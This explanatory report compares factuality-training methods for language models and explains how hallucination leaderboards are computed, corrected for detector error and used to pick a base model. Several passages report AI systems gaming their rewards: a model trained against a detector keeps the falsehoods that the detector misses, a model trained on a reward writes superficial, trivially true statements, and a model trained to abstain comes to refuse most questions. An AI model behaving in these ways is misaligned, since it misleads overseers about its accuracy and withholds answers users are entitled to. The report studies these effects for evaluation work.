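The audit also suggests that the relevance filter was too strict. Of the claims it kept, 99% were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were off-topic, so the true share of long answers with off-topic claims is probably below two-fifths.

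### The case for the original methods

The common tests were a weak trial of some methods. Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and with an adapter instead of full fine-tuning. Before testing it, they predicted that its gain would be much smaller than the published one, and they say the run shows only what a tenth of the training can do. They trained each method once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.

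Some substitutions removed important parts of a method. In the common test of FLAME, Llama 3.1 8B learned from responses that Llama 2 70B had written instead of from its own. FAITH ran without its corrector, because the necessary data weren't available in time, and its reinforcement learning covered about a fifth of one pass through the prompts. KnowRL was designed for short questions, so its poor biographies are weak evidence of whether it works as intended. Amatya and colleagues justify testing FAITH on long answers by noting that Dong and colleagues present it as a general method.

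Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about differences between the papers and the released material. Only the FAITH team had replied when the study came out. They supplied the missing data for the corrector and confirmed that one configuration file was lost. None of the teams seems to have published a response by early December 2026.

There is independent evidence that a reward like FactGRPO's can work with more training. Chen and colleagues tested a VeriScore reward against their own, and the VeriScore reward reduced the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers by about a third. They had little reason to make a competing method look good, and they didn't measure the result with the same models that supplied the reward. But their version of the VeriScore reward had no relevance term, and the trained model tended to write superficial, trivially true statements.

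Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, found a related problem when they trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 models at Baidu. Rewards based on FActScore consistently raised precision but lowered recall. Their alternative also rewards the model for covering a checklist of facts. To build the checklist, they sample eight answers per question from the base model and keep the important claims that Wikipedia supports. This rewards the model for stating facts it already knows, so it loses some of that reward if it avoids errors by leaving them out.

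## Choosing a base model by its hallucination rate

None of the five methods in the independent tests clearly made Llama 3.1 8B more factual, but the models a developer could start from vary widely in hallucination rate. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, compares two large Chinese models with downloadable weights. On the same leaderboard, GLM-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 28% and DeepSeek V4 Pro had a rate of 94%. Choosing the model with the lower rate takes no training, but leaderboards use "hallucination rate" for several different quantities, and further training can change a model's rate more than the choice of model does.

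### What the leaderboards count

Those two figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built the original from 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions, because the company removed those that had become too easy. Models answer without tools. If $C$ answers are right, $W$ are wrong and $P$ are partly right, and the model declines $N$ questions, the two main scores are

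$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{W}{W+P+N},\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{C-W}{C+W+P+N}$$

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, not how often its users see a wrong answer.

On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). These scores imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and has a hallucination rate of about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, is third at 8%. In an earlier snapshot of the leaderboard, a model with about 1 billion parameters had the lowest rate, at 1%. Models that small can't store many obscure facts, so they must get these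 rates mainly by declining to answer.

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so such a model would get a third of the index points available for this test.

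Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, measures intrinsic hallucination instead. Each model summarises a set of articles that the company keeps private. Vectara then runs its own detector, HHEM, which gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and counts any summary below 0.5 as a hallucination:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{summaries that score below 0.5}}{\text{summaries scored}}$$

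An output with one invented detail counts the same as an output with ten if both score below the threshold. A model's stored knowledge hardly matters here because the article contains everything it needs.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, test something closer to a research assistant. They start from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and require the model to cite a source for its factual statements. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so an early mistake can spread through the conversation. The judge searches the web and reads the full text of sources to see whether they support what the model wrote. The rate is roughly

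$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{statements without real support}}{\text{statements checked}}$$

According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, about 30%. Its rate without search was about 60%. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had a rate of 38.2%. Developers should compare models using only the scores for the setup their product will have, with or without search.

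Google's FACTS benchmark reports accuracy, so higher is better. It averages four tests, which cover answering from memory, answering with search, answering from a supplied document and answering questions about images. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that accuracy on images was below 50%, and that Google, which made the benchmark, also had the top model on it. Model rankings also changed from test to test, so a developer who needs only one of the four abilities should use the score for that test instead of the average.

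### More right answers and a worse rate

Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 700 | 150 | 150 | 150/300 = 50% | 55 |
| Model B | 300 | 210 | 490 | 210/700 = 30% | 9 |

Model A gives more than twice as many right answers and fewer wrong ones, yet its hallucination rate is much higher. This is because the rate is calculated only over the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Model A has just 300 of these, and it guesses wrong on half of them.

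This happens with real models. After GLM-5.2 came out, the forum commenter aesthesia pointed out that a rate of this kind depends on the model not knowing the answer, so it isn't the chance of meeting a hallucination in everyday use. Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of 36% and an accuracy of 47%. GLM-5.2 had a rate of 28% and an accuracy of 25%. Multiplying each model's rate by its share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions that it got wrong:

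$$0.36\times 0.53=19\%\ \text{for Opus},\qquad 0.28\times 0.75=21\%\ \text{for GLM}$$

Opus gave slightly fewer wrong answers and almost twice as many right ones. On this evidence, GLM-5.2 is the better choice only if users ask exclusively questions that neither model can answer.

Accuracy and hallucination rate can also rise together from one version of a model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The newer model tried to answer more often. Its right and wrong answers both rose by about 1.8 points as a share of all questions, so the two models' net scores were level. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, Fable 5 is the better choice, even though Fable 5.1 set the record for accuracy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's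 Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes a similar case, in which Opus 5 gained 7 points over Opus 4.8 on the benchmark while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%.

The blog post on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro concludes instead that very large models don't learn to admit ignorance, but size is a poor explanation. As aesthesia notes, DeepSeek V4 Flash is less than half the size of GLM-5.2 and topped the table of hallucination rates, while the tiny models mentioned above are near the bottom. How the maker trained a model to handle doubt probably matters more than its size.

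### When the order reverses between tests

GLM-5.2's hallucination rate really is low. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports a rate of 28.1%, with the model attempting 47% of the questions and achieving 25.1% accuracy. A much higher rate has also circulated, 74.8% on HalluHard without web search. Fan and colleagues' HalluHard paper can't confirm that figure because it was published four months before GLM-5.2 appeared, but the figure is plausible and wouldn't contradict the 28.1%.

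The two rates have different denominators. GLM-5.2 got its 28% by declining more than half of the questions, and about 45% of the answers it did give were wrong. HalluHard counts the statements a model makes, and a statement fails if it is false or if its cited source doesn't support it. If 60% of a model's statements were true, and 45% of the true ones had a citation that supported them, only 27% would pass and the hallucination rate would be 73%. Recalling exact citations without a search tool is hard for any model, as Opus 4.5's 60% hallucination rate shows.

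A test by the research firm AIMultiple reverses the ranking of another pair of models. In AIMultiple's *AI Hallucination*, models read transcripts of company earnings calls and answer questions about figures that the transcripts don't contain. One question is about research spending at Lennar, a homebuilder that never reports any. The correct response is "Not mentioned". The firm used transcripts that came out after the models' training data ended, and rejected any question whose keywords appeared in the text.

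| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly (AA-Omniscience) | 86% | 36% |
| Correct refusals to supply a missing figure (AIMultiple) | 98.1% | 81.4% |

GPT-5.5 seems prone to hallucination on the first test but not on the second. The first test relies on a model's memory, while the second requires it to recognize when a document doesn't contain the answer. AIMultiple used only 14 transcripts, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the reversal. Someone building a tool to answer questions about company filings would choose GPT-5.5 based on AIMultiple's test, but would reject it based on the better-known leaderboard.

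### Correcting for the detector's errors

Even when the test suits the purpose, the detector's mistakes distort the rate. Let $p$ be the true share of responses with a hallucination. The detector flags a share TPR of those and a share FPR of the sound ones, so the share it flags in total is

$$q=\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $q-\text{FPR}=p\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$, and so

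$$p=\frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If the detector has the same error rates on every model, the correction changes the estimated hallucination rates but not the ranking, because $p$ rises whenever $q$ does. The ranking can be wrong when the detector catches a larger share of one model's hallucinations than another's. Suppose it flags 5% of sound responses from both model A and model B, but catches 90% of A's hallucinations and only 60% of B's.

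| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 12% | 15% |
| Hallucinations caught | 0.90 × 12% = 10.8% | 0.60 × 15% = 9.0% |
| False alarms | 0.05 × 88% = 4.4% | 0.05 × 85% = 4.3% |
| Rate on the leaderboard | 15.2% | 13.3% |

B ranks first on the leaderboard, although A is the more truthful model. Applying the formula with each model's own true positive rate recovers the correct hallucination rates, 12% for A and 15% for B. Using the average true positive rate of 75% instead gives 14.6% for A and 11.8% for B, which keeps B first and widens the gap.

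Miss rates do differ this much between models. Rajput and colleagues' verifier missed far more of the wrong answers from a larger Qwen model than from a very small one, so a leaderboard that doesn't correct for misses probably understates the hallucination rates of stronger models. False alarm rates can differ too. The metrics that Godbole and Jia tested were biased against heavily paraphrased text, so a model that rewords its sources would look worse than one that copies them.

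The correction can be large. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a table of results from March 2026, lists a Vectara detector that raised no false alarms but found only 26.9% of the hallucinated answers. A detector called RT4CHART found 71.8% on the same set, and 84.5% of its flags were correct. If the Vectara detector performed that way on a leaderboard, a published rate of 5% would mean a true rate of 5/0.269, or about 19%. The answers in that set differ from summaries by current models, so this calculation shows how large the error could be but can't be used to correct a published score. Vectara knows about the problem. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, say they built a second leaderboard because of the limitations of existing detectors. In it, a language model judges each output using examples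 labelled by people.

The formula also needs good estimates of the detector's error rates, which require many labeled responses. Suppose reviewers label 300 of model B's responses and find 45 hallucinations, 27 of which the detector had flagged. The detector's true positive rate is then 60%, give or take 14 points. Putting 46% and 74% into the formula gives hallucination rates of 12% to 20% for model B. Counting the 45 hallucinations among the 300 responses gives 15%, give or take 4 points, which is about as precise and requires no formula. When the hallucination rate is low, the formula can even give a negative result, for example if a detector that normally flags 5% of sound responses by chance flags only 4% of a very accurate model's output.

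### What matters if the developer will train the model further

A base model needs the qualities that training can't easily supply, mainly stored knowledge, whereas a finished product must already have a low rate of wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning teaches a model new facts slowly and can harm it in the process. Teaching a model to decline to answer is much easier. When TruthRL trained Llama to do this, the model lost only about one in thirty of its right answers.

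Suppose a developer is choosing between two open models. One is like GLM-5.2, with 25% of answers right, 21% wrong and the rest declined. The other almost always answers, and gets 40% right and 56% wrong, for a hallucination rate of 93%. The second could still be the better base model. If training changed its right and wrong answers in the same proportions as TruthRL changed Llama's, it would get 39% right and 22% wrong. That is about as many errors as the cautious model makes, with about one and a half times as many right answers. The cautious model would have less to gain from this training, because its maker has already done much of it. The proportions come from a model with 8 billion parameters, so the example shows only why accuracy is worth considering separately from hallucination rate.

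Makers can also quickly change how willing a model is to decline to answer. In February, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GLM-5's hallucination rate was 56 points lower than its predecessor GLM-4.7's, mainly because GLM-5 abstained more. The benchmark score rose from −36 for GLM-4.7 to −1 for GLM-5. This is only indirect evidence about tuning, since the two are different models, but it fits the idea that a hallucination rate reflects the maker's choices at least as much as what the model knows.

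No published study seems to have measured the hallucination rates of many base models before and after training them all in the same way. The closest evidence comes from the two experiments with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B in the section on abstention. The table below gives the share of all questions that each model answered wrongly in the experiments by Wei and colleagues (first four rows) and Gao and colleagues (last three).

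| Test and reward | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after | Did the better model stay ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, binary | 53.1% → 63.3% | 61.4% → 70.6% | Yes |
| From memory, TruthRL | 53.1% → 20.5% | 61.4% → 12.9% | No |
| With retrieval, binary | 54.1% → 47.7% | 46.5% → 50.1% | No |
| With retrieval, TruthRL | 54.1% → 18.8% | 46.5% → 14.6% | Yes |
| Natural Questions, binary | 55.3% → 43.7% | 44.5% → 63.0% | No |
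| Natural Questions, TruthRL | 55.3% → 11.5% | 44.5% → 5.1% | Yes |
| Natural Questions, KARL | 55.3% → 16.7% | 44.5% → 24.2% | No |

The model with fewer wrong answers before training also had fewer afterwards in only three of the seven cases. The reward better predicted which model would finish with fewer wrong answers. It was always Qwen under TruthRL's reward and always Llama under the other two. The lead in right answers was more stable, as Llama began well ahead in five of the cases and stayed ahead in all five. Two models and overlapping experiments can't establish a rule, but these results don't support the assumption that a low hallucination rate survives training.

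Frequent abstention in the base model can even be a drawback. It leaves less for later training to improve, and it may increase until the model refuses most questions, as it did with Qwen on Natural Questions.

A more useful quality is an internal difference between what the model knows and what it doesn't. A developer can look for this by measuring the semantic entropy of the model's sampled answers. If the answers agree when the model is right and differ when it is wrong, training can use that signal to teach the model to decline. If the model repeats its errors consistently, a reward for abstaining may teach it to decline everything or nothing. The same samples show how much training signal GRPO would get, since it needs responses to the same question with different scores.

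Leaderboards also test finished chat models. A developer who starts from the version that has had only pretraining doesn't get the caution that its maker added later, or the loss of factual precision that Lin and colleagues found after standard instruction tuning. Many of the top models aren't available as base models, because their makers don't release the weights.

### Leaked questions, single runs and changes of grader

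A model may do well on a test because the test questions were in its training data. Artificial Analysis keeps some AA-Omniscience questions private and compares scores on them with scores on the public ones. Across 86 models in October 2026, the two sets of net scores had a correlation of 0.991, and models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions. Widespread memorisation would have raised the public scores, so these results are good evidence against it. The average could still hide a single model that had memorised the public questions. The comparison also can't detect whether a developer trained a model on similar questions, since that would raise both scores. Vectara guards against memorisation by using private articles, and AIMultiple does so by using recent transcripts.

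Chance affects hallucination rates more than most tables show. The company runs each of the 3,000 questions once, and reasoning models usually run at a temperature of 0.6, so a second run would produce some different answers. The rate is also less precise for more accurate models, because it is calculated only from the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. For a model with an accuracy of 25%, that is 2,250 questions, and a hallucination rate of 28% has a margin of error of about 2 points (95% confidence). For a model with an accuracy of 79%, it is 630 questions, and a rate of 57% has a margin of about 4 points.

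These margins don't cover changes to the test itself. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for AA-Omniscience. The company said most models moved by less than a point on its overall index. Yet Fable 5's hallucination rate was 48% in the June blog post and 63.6% in the company's own September figures. The new grader is the most likely cause, though not the only possible one. This 16-point difference is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models, so comparing a new model's rate with an old one from a launch announcement can be badly misleading. Judges and evidence sources cause similar shifts in other metrics, as the previous section described.

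A leaderboard score listed under one model's name sometimes includes answers from another model. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5 sent 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions to Opus 4.8. The published score therefore describes what a customer of the service would get, rather than either model alone.

### One detector for choosing and for training

Choosing a base model with a detector and then training with the same detector compounds its errors. In the example with models A and B, the detector favours B because it misses 40% of B's hallucinations. If the developer picks B and uses the detector as the reward, training gets no signal from exactly those mistakes. Suppose training removed every hallucination that the detector can see and added no new ones:

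$$A:\ 12\%\times(1-0.9)=1.2\%,\qquad B:\ 15\%\times(1-0.6)=6\%$$

A gap of 3 points before training becomes a fivefold difference, and the detector would report that both models were free of hallucinations.

B's advantage may also come from its maker having trained it against the same detector, or a similar one that misses the same falsehoods. Cundy and Gleave's experiments showed that training against a detector can leave a model with mostly the falsehoods that the detector misses. Such a model would score very well on a leaderboard that uses that detector. Buyers can rarely find out which detectors a maker used, so the practical defence is to compare models using a check that works differently from both the public leaderboards and the planned reward.

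### Choosing on the buyer's own prompts

Public scores are good for cutting a long list of models to three or four. Choosing among those requires testing them on the buyer's own prompts, and the following procedure is one way to do it.

1. **Set the price of an error.** Decide how many right answers would make up for one wrong answer, and call this $c$. Each model's score is then its share of right answers minus $c$ times its share of wrong ones. For a search assistant $c$ might be 1, and for drug doses it might be 50 or more.

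2. **Collect the prompts.** Take about 800 from real use, or write them to match it, and keep them off public websites. Include some that have no answer, such as questions about figures missing from a document. Set aside a quarter for the last step.

3. **Run every candidate in the same way.** Use the system prompt, search tool and documents that the product will have. Run each prompt three times, since one run can't show how much the answers vary.

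4. **Record more than one number.** For short questions, count right answers, wrong answers and refusals. For long responses, count supported and unsupported claims. A single hallucination rate would hide the differences between the two models in the first table.

5. **Label a sample from each model.** Have people check some responses that the detector flagged and some that it passed, without knowing which model wrote them. If $a$ is the share of flagged responses that really contain hallucinations, and $b$ is the share of passed ones that do, the true rate is

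$$p=q\,a+(1-q)\,b$$

For model B, about 68% of flagged responses and 6.9% of passed ones would contain a hallucination, which gives 0.133 × 0.68 + 0.867 × 0.069 = 15%. This method doesn't require estimating the detector's true positive rate. It also shows when the detector misses one model's errors, because $b$ will be high for that model.

6. **Compare the models prompt by prompt.** Telling a rate of 12% from one of 15% would take about 2,000 checked responses per model if each model had different prompts. With the same prompts, the number could fall to about 800, for example if both models fail on 9% of prompts, A alone fails on 3% and B alone on 6%. If the results are too close to separate, treat the models as equal and decide on cost, speed or licence.

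7. **If further training is planned, train the finalists briefly.** Before that, sample each model about 16 times per prompt to see how often it gives both right and wrong answers. Then give the best two the same short round of training, and test them on the prompts set aside earlier, with a detector that played no part in the training. A short run can understate what a long one would achieve, as the reproduction of FactGRPO did, so it is better at revealing a model that collapses into refusals than at predicting the final score.
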